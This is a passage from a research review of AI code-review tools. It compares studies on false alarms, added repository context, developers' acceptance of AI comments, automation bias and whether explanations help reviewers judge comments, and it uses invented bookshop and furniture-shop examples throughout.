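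Useful comments were somewhat shorter, with a median of 356 characters against 405, but the researchers call this effect negligible. A language model also graded each comment's writing from 1 to 10. The median grades for clarity and relevance were the same in both groups, and the median for conciseness was 7 for useful comments and 6 for the others.

Even with all the features together, the statistical model did little better than chance. Given one useful comment and one that developers hadn't acted on, it would pick the useful one 58% of the time, rather than 50%. This suggests that developers' decisions depended mostly on things outside the text, such as what they knew about the project. It doesn't measure how well the surface of a comment reveals a false alarm, because usefulness in this sense isn't the same as correctness.

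### Does more context reduce false alarms?

An obvious remedy is to give the AI reviewer more of the repository. At the bookshop, it would need the files that call the shipping function. Studies from 2026 disagree about how much this helps, partly because "more context" can mean adding a few snippets or letting the reviewer search the whole repository freely.

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 200 pull requests from 50 repositories, for which software engineers had checked a list of 1,505 valid comments. In one condition, the models saw the change with the pull request's title and description. In another, they ran inside Claude Code, an agent that selects which files to read.

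| Model | Precision, no added context | Precision, agent | Recall, no added context | Recall, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.7% | 39.9% | 42.9% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 9.4% | 15.3% | 27.4% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.6% | 11.0% | 36.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.0% | 9.9% | 47.1% | 3.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 11.3% | 11.5% | 27.6% | 4.7% |

The agent had higher precision with every model, but only Claude's gain was large, and recall fell sharply for all five. For every 100 pieces of changed code, Claude without added context posted about 172 comments, of which 15 matched the list. As an agent, it posted about 9, of which 3 or 4 matched. Some of the gain may therefore come from posting only the safest comments rather than from information in the other files. The precision figures are probably all too low, because a correct comment that is missing from the list counts as wrong.

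A model can be right without having seen the evidence. In the same benchmark, the engineers marked 233 of the comments as requiring information from outside the changed file. With no added context, the models still found between 18% and 43% of the problems those comments described. The title and description may have helped, but the models probably guessed many of the problems from what usually goes wrong in similar code, as the AI reviewer may have done at the furniture shop.

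Zhang and colleagues had a search model add the three pieces of code that most resembled the change, but precision moved by less than one percentage point for all five models and fell for four of them. A file that resembles the shipping function may well not call it.

Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, found that added context made reviews worse. He first gave eight models 100 pull requests with a summary and the diff, then added information about the surrounding code, and finally outlines of the tests. All eight scored lower with the fullest version than with the first, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.190 to 0.122. Kumar concludes that the models struggle to keep their attention on the changed lines. However, even the fullest version had only about 2,500 tokens (fragments of text), far fewer than a typical repository. The score also combines recall, precision and several other measures, so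 a drop doesn't necessarily mean more false alarms.

Kumar's marking scheme shows how hard it is to count false alarms. Another language model labelled each comment fabricated if it referred to code outside the context or got a fact wrong, and plausible if it described the visible code correctly but no human reviewer had made the same point. The warning at the bookshop would probably pass as plausible, because the judge couldn't see the checkout page either.

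In the study of Go code by Sun, Guan and colleagues, giving the model the rest of the function and similar code from the same pull request helped it find what human reviewers had found. The share of cases in which at least one of its comments led to the same edit as the human review rose from 21.8% to 25.6%. Adding definitions and the places that use each name, which could have settled the null warning, brought no further gain. But this measure counts only problems found, not false alarms avoided, so it could easily miss the benefit of that added context.

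Results on finding bugs outside code review are also mixed. *Antaeus* (2026) describes a system that searches repositories for security holes and gives the model selected context. With Claude Opus 4.7, it found 20 of 35 known holes, while the best alternative found 13. It also raised more false alarms than agents that chose their own files, which the paper attributes to the system examining every function while the agents examined only some. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that a language model could separate a rule-based checker's true warnings from its false ones with 93% to 94% accuracy. Most of those warnings involved only short pieces of code, and models still struggled when the answer lay in another part of the program.

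A more selective approach lets the model request the code it needs. *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors* (2025) applies this to a rule-based checker's warnings that a value may be null. The model first receives only the function that contains the warning. In the paper's example, that function calls `check()` before it uses the value. The model reports that it is uncertain and requests the code of `check()`, which guarantees that the value isn't null. At the bookshop, the model would request every caller of `shipping_cost`, because the warning is correct if even one caller skips the check.

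None of these methods can retrieve a decision that nobody wrote down. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues found their organization's efforts to improve the conditions for review, such as documenting unwritten knowledge for AI tools, among the most helpful measures. The team that wanted an error at run time could explain this in the reviewer's instruction file, but somebody would first have to realise that the decision needed explaining.

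## Do developers trust AI review comments too much or too little?

Records from real projects show how often developers act on AI comments, but rarely which comments were right. A low rate could therefore reflect either unfair suspicion or good judgement. Experiments can help tell these apart, because researchers who plant the defects know what was wrong with the code.

### How often developers act on AI comments

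Sun and colleagues, whose study of 16 GitHub review tools came up earlier, also traced what happened after the tools commented. They found 22,326 AI comments in 178 repositories and kept only those in English on pull requests that were later merged, which left 4,486 comments by four tools. For comparison, they collected 1,166 comments by human reviewers in the same repositories over the same period.

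Language models did most of the sorting. GPT-4.1 decided whether a comment contained a specific suggestion someone could act on. o3-mini then compared the reviewed version of the file with the merged version to judge whether the author had followed the suggestion. The models correctly judged whether a comment had led to a change in about 92% of a sample that people had also labelled.

| Reviewer | Comments | Made a specific suggestion | Led to a matching change |
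|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 2,831 | 59.6% | 4.2% |
| code-review-gpt | 773 | 80.3% | 0.9% |
| ai-pr-reviewer (from CodeRabbit) | 713 | 77.1% | 19.2% |
| ai-codereviewer | 169 | 94.1% | 6.5% |
| Human reviewers | 1,166 | 80.4% | 60.0% |

The paper's discussion describes the percentages in the last column as shares of the specific comments, but the table calculates them as shares of all comments. Among specific comments with a clear outcome, about 9% of the AI comments and 79% of the human ones led to a change. After four out of five AI comments, the file commented on didn't change before the merge.

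This could be large-scale under-reliance, but only if most of the comments were right. The tools ran on models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, and the most popular tool sent its model only the diff. When Zhang and colleagues gave newer models little more than a diff, 6% to 11% of the models' comments matched their list of valid ones. If the tools in Sun's study were no better, developers acted on roughly the right number of comments, though not necessarily the right ones. Developers also acted on 16.4% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's specific comments when it used a GPT-4 model and 5.5% when it used GPT-3.5. They may have been responding to quality, although different projects used different models.

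In *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice*, Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024) tested RevMate, a tool that used GPT-4o to suggest comments to the person reviewing a change. The reviewer could accept, edit or reject each comment before the code's author saw it. Over six weeks at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Ubisoft, a video game company, 59 reviewers judged about 1,600 comments in 587 reviews.

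The reviewers accepted 8.1% of the comments at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft. They marked another 14.6% at Mozilla and 20.5% at Ubisoft as valuable tips without accepting them. They accepted about 18% of the comments on refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does), but only about 5% of those on how the code works. Comments on how the code works made up roughly four fifths of the total.

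Comments about how code works may have been wrong more often, but they are also harder to check. The median extra time was 43 seconds per review. With nearly three comments per review on average, that leaves about 16 seconds for each, which is enough to judge a suggested variable name but probably not to find every caller of a function. Some of the rejected comments may therefore have been right.

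At Ubisoft, AI comments that a reviewer had accepted led to revisions about as often as comments written by people (74% compared with 73%). Code authors evidently didn't discount AI comments that a colleague had vetted, though they may not always have known that an AI wrote them.

### Why a resolved comment may still be wrong

Other field studies report much higher figures. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) examined 1,408 comments that an AI reviewer made at Beko, a household appliance maker. Developers labelled 73.8% of them "Resolved" and 21.3% "Won't Fix". The resolved share ranged from 55% in one project to 90% in another. Cynthia and colleagues found a similar overall share for Copilot.

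Beko's resolution rate counts discussions that developers labeled "Resolved", while Sun and colleagues looked for changes in the code, so these figures don't show that developers at Beko trusted their tool far more than those in Sun's sample did. Beko's policy had a third label, "Closed", for sound comments that the developer chose not to implement. The Beko study warns that developers may have picked "Resolved" when the policy called for another label.

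*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing the thread, and fixing the problem. Any of these can happen without the others, but a resolution rate can conflate them. The paper also notes that some tools now resolve comments automatically, so a "resolved" label may not record a person's decision.

The two shops show how measuring accuracy by resolved threads misleads. At the bookshop, where the warning about a missing address is a false alarm, the programmer may restore the deleted line because that takes one minute and arguing takes ten. The thread is then resolved, so the false alarm counts as a success. At the furniture shop, where the warning is right, a programmer might see a check on the checkout page and close the thread without changing anything. This also counts as resolved, but the nightly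 job still crashes. A third programmer might leave the thread open and fix the nightly job a week later in another pull request. The AI's comment then counts as unresolved, although she believed it and acted on it.

Measuring changes in the code avoids some of these errors but introduces others. Google's AutoCommenter is an AI reviewer that checks code against the company's best practices. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) estimates how often developers resolve its comments by comparing earlier and later versions of the code and checking whether the tool would still make the same comment. If it wouldn't, the developer may have resolved the comment, but an unrelated edit could have had the same effect.

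Asking developers directly doesn't produce much data either. Developers gave explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up, on only about 10% of AutoCommenter's comments in code review and only 2% of those in their editors. Yet they hovered the mouse over about half of the comments in their editors, so many developers seem to have read comments without giving feedback.

Even a thread with a full discussion can be hard to score. Sun and colleagues describe one in which CodeRabbit's tool reviewed a test for code that thins out a series of measurements. The tool suggested checking that the first and last times stayed exactly the same. A senior developer refused, first because thinning data needn't preserve the end points, and then because rounding would make the exact check fail. The tool then proposed a check that allowed for rounding, and he accepted it. The thread is recorded as a comment that led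 to a change, even though the original comment was partly wrong and his first refusal was partly right.

### Why developers turn comments down

Reading the replies gives a better idea of what developers thought. Cirisci, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Developer-Analyzer Interactions in Code Reviews*, did this at Amazon Web Services for CodeGuru, a static analyser that comments on internal code reviews. CodeGuru follows fixed rules, so its mistakes may differ from those of an AI reviewer, but its comments appear in the same place and ask for the same kind of decision. Over 15% of them received a reply. Two experts labelled each of 100 conversations independently and then agreed on a final label:

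| What the conversation showed | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Accepted the finding and the proposed fix | 54 |
| Rejected the finding in this context | 15 |
| Accepted the finding but was confused about the fix | 8 |
| Unrelated to the finding | 8 |
| Accepted the finding but rejected the fix | 6 |
| Considered the tool wrong | 6 |
| Was confused about the finding | 3 |

Developers called the tool wrong in only 6 conversations. In 21 others, they found the warning irrelevant to their situation or disliked the fix. In one of these, CodeGuru flagged a time without a time zone. The reviewer asked for the change if it wasn't much work, but agreed to skip it after the developer showed that it would bring no benefit because the system ran on one time zone. The warning was correct, but the team had a good reason to ignore it, so counting their decision as under-reliance would be a mistake.

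Another 11 conversations showed confusion about the finding or the fix. A developer who ignores a comment because she doesn't understand it hasn't judged whether it's right, and she might have acted on a clearer one.

The sample includes only conversations between at least two people. It leaves out developers who thought a warning was nonsense and said nothing, so the true share of warnings that developers considered wrong may be much higher. The labels are also uncertain, because the two experts agreed on only 78 of the 100 cases before they conferred.

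### When reviewers start from an AI review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in Java and Python programs for a controlled experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. The programs were 75 to 528 lines long and included a maze generator, a to-do list and a tic-tac-toe game. The problems ranged from misleading documentation and duplicated code to faulty logic. The researchers left out bugs that would crash a program because participants would have found them too easily.

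The 29 participants had an average of 11 years' programming experience, and all but one were professional developers. They reviewed whole programs under three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. In the first, they worked without help. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, through the paid version of ChatGPT, and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they started from a review that identified every planted problem. The researchers wrote this review, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told participants that a tool had generated it.

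| | No help | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that reviewers kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Reviewers reported more issues when they started from ChatGPT's comments than when they worked alone, but they found no more of the planted problems. ChatGPT's review already contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If we treat the averages as exact and assume that reviewers kept all of these, they added only 8 percentage points, or about 14% of what ChatGPT missed. Working alone, they found half of all the planted problems. If they had also found half of what ChatGPT missed, the total would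 have been 71%. This comparison probably overstates the loss, because the problems ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too.

The comments also showed where the reviewers had looked. Those who worked alone commented on a wide range of lines, while those who started with a supplied review mostly stayed near the lines it mentioned. In one Java program, three people working alone found eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned. Three people given ChatGPT's review found only three such issues.

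Two developers from outside the experiment rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the extra issues that people found unaided averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's extra issues averaged 1.6. One of its low-rated comments praised a method and suggested explaining the conditions in it. ChatGPT also missed a serious bug in a number converter, which used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

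Neither kind of supplied review saved a measurable amount of time, even when it was complete and correct. Tufano and colleagues attribute this to the need to interpret each comment and check it against the code. The lack of time savings suggests that reviewers didn't trust the comments blindly, since simply accepting them should have been faster. The reviewers' confidence in their work, which they rated from 1 to 5, also didn't change.

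The experiment was too small to measure precisely how ChatGPT's review affected the odds of finding a planted problem. Its statistical model estimates almost no effect, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a halving or a doubling of those odds.

GPT-4 is also several generations behind the models in use in late 2026. A newer model would probably miss fewer of the planted problems, so reviews that began from it would be more complete even if people searched no harder. If a tool found 80% of the problems, a person who caught 14% of the rest would bring the total to about 83%, and a person who caught half of the rest would bring it to 90%. A better tool reduces the harm from narrowed attention but doesn't remove the narrowing. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a study of review agents, still warns against over-trust, based on a controlled experiment with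 these findings, presumably this one.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search and judgement. It leads to errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out.

At the bookshop, adding an unnecessary address check because the AI reviewer asked for one would be an error of commission, though a fairly harmless one. The next line of the function looks up the customer's country in a table of shipping zones. If the shop has just started selling to Norway and nobody has added it to the table, the lookup will fail. A human reviewer who deals with the address warning and then approves the change may make an error of omission by missing this problem, which she would have spotted on her own.

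The experiment by Tufano and colleagues is better evidence of omission than of commission. Reviewers given ChatGPT's comments added an average of 4.7 issues of their own, compared with 7.7 for reviewers who started without a supplied review. The reviewers with ChatGPT's comments also deleted about a fifth of its issues, so they weren't accepting everything. But the researchers planted defects in the code and no false comments in the reviews, so the figures measure how many of ChatGPT's issues people kept, not how many of those were true. Testing for commission would require giving reviewers some comments that the researchers knew to be false.

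An incidental result from Amazon comes closer to such a test, though the task was sorting conversations rather than reviewing code. Cirisci and colleagues had the language model Claude 2.1 label 100 conversations that experts had also labeled, and it disagreed with the experts' final labels on 43. When the experts read Claude's reasons, a majority of them were willing to switch to its label in 31 of those cases. Claude switched in only 3 when shown the experts' labels. Cirisci and colleagues conclude that Claude was more accurate than the experts, but also remark on how easily the experts were swayed.

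One example makes the second reading more plausible. CodeGuru had recommended adding a time zone, and the developers then discussed how to name a job after a restart. The experts first labelled this as accepting both the finding and the fix, then agreed with Claude's argument that the developers accepted the finding but were confused about the fix. However, nobody in the conversation accepted the recommendation or expressed confusion about it, so the available label "unrelated" arguably fits better than either.

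### False alarms and the comments nobody reads

Developers can stop reading a tool's comments if it raises many false alarms. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, interviewed seven people at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, about how they review code. One software engineer said of automated checks that "if they're not good enough, you stop reading them", and that people miss the real issues when there are too many false alarms.

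Ignoring a noisy tool can be reasonable, but it is easy to overdo. If fixing a real problem saves 60 minutes and checking a comment takes 5, as assumed earlier, checking every comment from a tool that is right only 30% of the time would still save an average of 13 minutes per comment. A developer who ignores 100 of these comments loses almost 22 hours. This estimate leaves out the interruption, which may slow developers down by more than the check itself.

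This kind of under-reliance also tends to last. A developer who applies a wrong fix may see a test fail and become more careful, but one who has stopped reading the comments gets no new evidence about them. If the vendor replaces the model and 75% of the comments are now right, she has no way to notice.

Vague comments add to the noise from false alarms. In Sun's data, about 40% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's comments made no specific suggestion. The tool often commented that it was difficult to provide further suggestions without more context. Its default prompt is short and general, and the tool posts a comment on each file it reviews. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) describes a test in which the prompt asked for a critical review that would "include only things to improve". Experts who read the results complained of wrong variable types, irrelevant or incorrect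 points, and wordiness. A prompt like this gives the model no obvious way to report that the code is fine, which may cause false alarms.

Developers may also respond better to reviews they have asked for. They acted on 12.8% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's specific comments when someone had to request the review for a pull request, compared with 6.8% when it ran every time. Sun and colleagues suggest that getting many unrequested comments makes developers less willing to respond. But developers may also request reviews for the changes they are least sure about, where there are more problems to find.

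Teams had the same problem with static analysers. Cirisci and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers ignored warnings that took too much effort to fix, didn't cause trouble in practice, or were hard to understand. Other studies they cite found that developers rated fewer than 5% of such comments, so Cirisci and colleagues used conversations instead. Amazon wanted to find out which of CodeGuru's hundreds of rules annoyed people so that it could suppress or improve them. Suppressing a rule is fairly precise, because switching off the one about time zones doesn't affect the one about passwords. An AI reviewer's comments don't come from separate rules, so telling it to stop mentioning missing addresses might also suppress the warning that the furniture shop needs.

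### How experience and stakes change trust

In Sun's data, the people who knew a project best acted on AI comments least. The table covers specific comments with a clear outcome.

| Author's earlier commits to the project | AI comments acted on | Human comments acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | 16.1% | 80.1% |
| 31 to 124 | 16.1% | 82.1% |
| 125 to 319 | 12.1% | 71.8% |
| 320 to 1,013 | 4.5% | 81.2% |
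| More than 1,013 | 3.3% | 60.7% |

The rate for AI comments fell by a factor of five while the rate for human comments stayed above 60%, so experienced authors weren't ignoring reviewers in general. However, the last figure for human comments is based on only 28 comments.

Both groups could be behaving sensibly. Newcomers probably make more mistakes that an AI reviewer can find, and experienced contributors know more about the project's decisions. But experienced contributors may dismiss a tool out of habit. Without knowing which comments were right, we can't tell how much each of these factors contributes to the gap.

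In the second part of their study, Aðalsteinsson and colleagues asked ten people at WirelessCar to review two real pull requests with an assistant based on OpenAI's o4-mini. For one, the assistant presented a full review at the start. For the other, it only answered questions, partly because Tufano had found that highlighted lines can draw attention away from the rest of the code. Four of the participants belonged to the team that owned the code.

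Most participants preferred to get the review first, especially for large changes and unfamiliar code. Some said they would rather ask questions when they knew the code well or wanted to keep control of the review. One said that for a small change with no risk he would "let AI do most of the work". This makes sense when the stakes are low, but relying on the tool in unfamiliar code is risky because mistakes are harder to notice there, as they were for Newman and colleagues' interviewees.

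Several participants were aware of the danger. One said the tool's suggestions might colour their view, and added, "I feel like maybe I could miss something else". Another worried about spending hours on a suggestion that turned out to be impossible. A third thought the tool would help overall, since a team that misses ten issues today might miss only two with it. These are the opinions of a handful of people the researchers watched at work, and the study didn't measure whether anyone's trust was well placed.

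Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, cover far more people in much less depth. They gathered articles and Reddit threads on code review and used a language model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100. From these they built a theory of how AI affects review. They mark only three relationships in it as contested, including the effect of automated review on code quality. One source claimed that CodeRabbit catches about 82% of planted bugs. Another said that automated review catches style problems but misses those that appear only when a system is busy. A third described a confident "critical" warning about a database query that was safe.

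Most of the material concerns people reviewing AI-written code, so it applies to AI reviewers only by analogy. The claim that polished work lowers a reviewer's guard probably applies to AI reviewers too, since a well-written comment could have the same effect as tidy code. The claim that a heavy workload makes people skim probably also applies. Some of the writers want teams to set the level of checking by risk, with human approval for important changes and automated checks for routine ones. Agarwal and colleagues treat the collection as argument rather than as a record of practice. The collection over-represents enthusiastic early users and includes some vendor advocacy.

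They also report that, among merged pull requests written by AI agents, the share that no human reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the figure for human-written code. But another study they cite found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. If trust in AI reviewers follows the same pattern, a team could adopt stricter rules while its members become less careful.

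### Telling the two errors apart

One team can easily trust AI review comments too much and too little at the same time. In the invented example below, an AI reviewer posts 50 comments to newcomers and 50 to core developers, and it is right equally often for each group.

| | Right, applied | Right, ignored | Wrong, applied | Wrong, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 32 | 2 | 13 | 3 |
| Core developers | 24 | 10 | 1 | 15 |
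| Whole team | 56 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

As with the two developers compared earlier, the problem isn't visible in the totals. The team applies 70 comments, close to the 68 that are correct, but it handles 26 wrongly by applying mistaken comments or ignoring correct ones. The newcomers apply 13 of their 16 mistaken comments, and the core developers ignore 10 of their 34 correct ones. Telling everyone to be more sceptical would help the newcomers but harm the core developers.

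To find this out, a team needs somebody to judge comments independently of what the author did with them. It could take a random sample of the comments that developers applied and another of those they ignored, and ask a person who knows the code to decide whether each was right. Let *A* be the share of comments applied, *r* the share of applied comments that were right, and *i* the share of ignored comments that were right. Then:

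- Wrong comments that developers applied make up *A*(1 − *r*) of the total.
- Right comments that they ignored make up (1 − *A*)*i*.
- The tool's precision is *Ar* + (1 − *A*)*i*.

For the whole team above, *A* is 0.7, *r* is 0.8 and *i* is 0.4, which gives 14%, 12% and 68%. A resolution rate gives at best the value of *A*. Checking 50 comments from each sample would estimate *r* to within about 11 percentage points and *i* to within about 14, which is rough but enough to detect a serious problem. Separating newcomers from core developers would take larger samples.

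The judges would also have to mark correct comments that didn't matter to the project, and the Amazon experts' disagreements suggest that this is hard to judge. For the sample of ignored comments, it would help to know whether the developer had opened each one, because someone who reads a correct comment and rejects it needs different help from someone who no longer reads any.

An audit of comments can't reveal errors of omission, because they involve problems the tool never mentioned. The same reviewer can be suspicious of every comment and still assume too readily that code the tool didn't flag is fine. To detect this, a team could choose half of its pull requests at random and withhold the AI review until the human reviewer has posted her own comments. If she finds many more problems on her own in that half than in the other, the AI review is probably narrowing her search. For the same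 reason, Tufano and colleagues suggest routinely showing the automated review second, and one of the WirelessCar developers independently proposed looking for issues first and then asking the assistant whether there were any more.

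## Do explanations help developers judge a comment?

An explanation beside a comment could help a developer tell correct comments from wrong ones, which would reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. But it could instead make every comment more convincing, so that she rejects fewer correct comments and applies more wrong ones. To find out which happens, researchers have to show people both correct and wrong advice, with and without explanations. The most direct experiment on AI code review used only correct advice.

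### More reasons, more trust

Gao and colleagues found that participants gave the highest trust ratings to one version of a tool but agreed most often with another. The study used nine pull requests to a public collection of simple Python algorithms. Each changed fewer than 55 lines, and a reader could understand it without opening other files. GPT-4o had reviewed each change and recommended accepting or rejecting it. For each change they read, the 34 participants made their own decision and wrote down why.

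Everyone worked under three conditions and reviewed an easy, a medium and a hard pull request in each:

- In the first condition, they saw only the AI's verdict, "accept" or "reject".
- In the second, they also saw the reasons for the verdict, a list of 5 to 10 points about the change. The lists averaged 320 words.
- In the third, they saw the verdict, the reasons and highlights on the relevant code. Hovering over a highlight opened a fuller explanation of what the AI had noticed there and how it affected the verdict. These explanations added an average of 473 words per pull request.

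After each condition, participants rated the tool on seven statements about trust, such as whether it was reliable and whether they liked using it for decisions.

| | Verdict only | Verdict with reasons | Reasons plus explanations tied to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean trust, out of 5 | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Decisions that agreed with the AI | 66.67% | 89.22% | 77.45% |
| Mean time per pull request | 164 seconds | 148 seconds | 166 seconds |

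Gao and colleagues compared the three conditions in pairs and corrected for the added risk that one of the three comparisons would show a difference by luck. After the correction, trust differed significantly only between the fullest explanations and the bare verdict, and agreement only between the verdict with reasons and the bare verdict. Review times did not differ significantly.

The fall in agreement from 89% to 77% is therefore uncertain. Gao and colleagues suggest that a detailed explanation gives people more to object to. The written answers offer some support, since every answer that expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning came from the condition with the fullest explanations. But the coders found only 20 references to the AI's recommendation in 306 answers, because most participants wrote about the code, especially how readable it was and whether it worked.

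One of the doubters accepted a change that the AI had recommended rejecting, writing, "The argumentation seems plausible to me, but the final decision contradicts it." Explanations should encourage this kind of careful reading, but the project had rejected the change, so the participant's decision was wrong by the study's standard.

### What the experiment could not measure

In all nine cases, the AI's recommendation matched the project's actual decision. A participant who disagreed with the AI was therefore always wrong, and one who accepted every recommendation without reading the code would have scored 100%. The results show that reasons can reduce under-reliance, since the share of correct recommendations that participants went against fell from 33% to 11%, but they can't show whether reasons help people catch the AI's mistakes.

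Suppose people who see only a verdict follow half of the wrong recommendations. Adding reasons might lower that share to 20% if the reasons help people judge the advice, or raise it to 70% if they only persuade. The published figures fit both outcomes equally well.

Gao and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this. It would test each of the three levels of explanation with both correct and flawed recommendations, for six combinations. The three with correct recommendations already exist, so the experiment would add the three with flawed ones, which would require more participants.

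The existing half also has weaknesses. The program that assigned pull requests to conditions used a faulty shuffle, so some pull requests appeared in certain conditions too often. If an obviously good change appeared more often with reasons than without, agreement would look higher with reasons, whatever those reasons contained. Gao and colleagues say they can't rule this out, although every participant saw all three conditions and all three levels of difficulty.

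The participants were paid $7 an hour through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and none had to work with the code afterwards. They had to know some Python, but only 16 listed a software development job. Eight were students and nine chose "Other" (the published counts add up to 33). The researchers excluded nobody, including one person who finished the whole session in just over four minutes.

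The task also differs from what developers usually do when they judge an AI comment. Participants judged a whole change, and everything they needed was on the screen. The deleted address check at the bookshop would not have qualified for the experiment, because the answer is in another file.

### When the advice is wrong

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations with both right and wrong AI advice, though on tasks far from programming. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the American law school entrance test. The researchers picked examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone (84% on the reviews and 65% on the test questions). If the AI had been much more accurate than the participants, any explanation that made them follow it blindly would have looked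 like a success.

About 100 people took part in each condition. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was a short written argument for the law questions, while for the reviews it highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.

When people saw only the AI's recommendation and score, they judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, better than either the AI or people working unaided. When they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, they judged 88% correctly. On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

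The law questions most closely resemble a mistaken review comment. The researchers took their arguments from a test preparation book, which explained only the correct answers, so one of them wrote a supporting argument for each wrong answer in the same tone and at the same length. Participants who accepted a wrong answer from the AI had therefore read a competent argument for it. A language model can also give a competent argument for a false alarm.

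Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on this task and learned to rely on it less. They had a good opportunity to learn because they found out after every answer whether they had been right, whereas a developer who changes code because of a false alarm may never find out that the comment was wrong.

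The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. An AI reviewer could do something similar by noting that its address warning doesn't apply if every caller checks the address first. This would at least tell the programmer what to look for.

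An explanation that only persuades can still improve results if the tool is right often enough. In the earlier example, a right fix saves 60 minutes and a wrong one wastes 30. If explanations raise the chance that a developer applies a comment by the same amount whether it is right or wrong, they save time on average when more than a third of the comments are right. So a company could find that explanations save time even though they don't help developers spot false alarms.

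### Explanations from language models

The explanations in Bansal's study came from an older technique or from people. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) finds a similar pattern with explanations written by language models. These explanations made people rely more on the models' answers, including the incorrect ones. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contained an inconsistency, and Gao's doubtful participant was reacting to such an inconsistency. But this helps only if mistaken explanations contradict themselves, and many don't. The bookshop's comment is consistent, since a missing address really would crash the function.

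*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also used law school entrance questions, with an AI that was right 60% of the time, and reported a more encouraging result.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Share of questions they answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 48.5% |
| The AI's predicted probabilities | 47.0% |
| Explanations by experts | 55.5% |
| Explanations by a language model | 72.5% |

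People who read the language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. Both figures were the highest of the four groups, so the explanations can't have worked only by persuading people to agree with the AI. Still, people failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. A law question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the question's text. A developer can check some review comments against the code they're attached to, such as one about an off-by-one error in a short loop, but not a comment that depends on code elsewhere.

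*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) is the study of code that comes closest to supplying the half missing from Gao's. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a condition is false. The assertions in this study described what should be true of a function's result, for example that a returned list is in order. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them for 26 short Python functions, and each function had one correct and one incorrect assertion.

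The 86 participants, all Python programmers, each judged ten assertions. Most assertions came with an explanatory comment in English. Some comments described the assertion exactly, while others added a condition it didn't contain, left one out, or did both. This let the researchers vary the quality of the explanation separately from the correctness of the code.

Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, so it didn't indicate when they were likely to be wrong.

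The comments brought no overall improvement. Poor comments lowered the odds of a correct judgement by 42% compared with exact ones. They also raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment. A poor explanation may therefore make a developer worse at judging the code and surer of her judgement.

Even an accurate comment may not reveal a mistake. One function in the paper reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Its assertion ignores pairs of equal numbers, so it wrongly raises an error for the list [2, 2]. The comment "looks for two different numbers closer than the threshold" would describe the assertion accurately, but a reader could easily accept it without noticing the mistake. Kaufman and colleagues also watched ten developers think aloud. The developers often compared parts of an assertion directly with the function's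 documentation, which may explain why they missed some errors that sounded right.

These participants judged assertions rather than review comments, and the functions were small enough to fit in an online survey. But both tasks require a similar skill, deciding whether a model's claim about some code is true. The results give little reason to expect that fluent explanations will help developers notice mistakes in review comments.

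### Explanations that make checking cheaper

People can make better use of an explanation when it saves them work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, they also saw the AI's route to its chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

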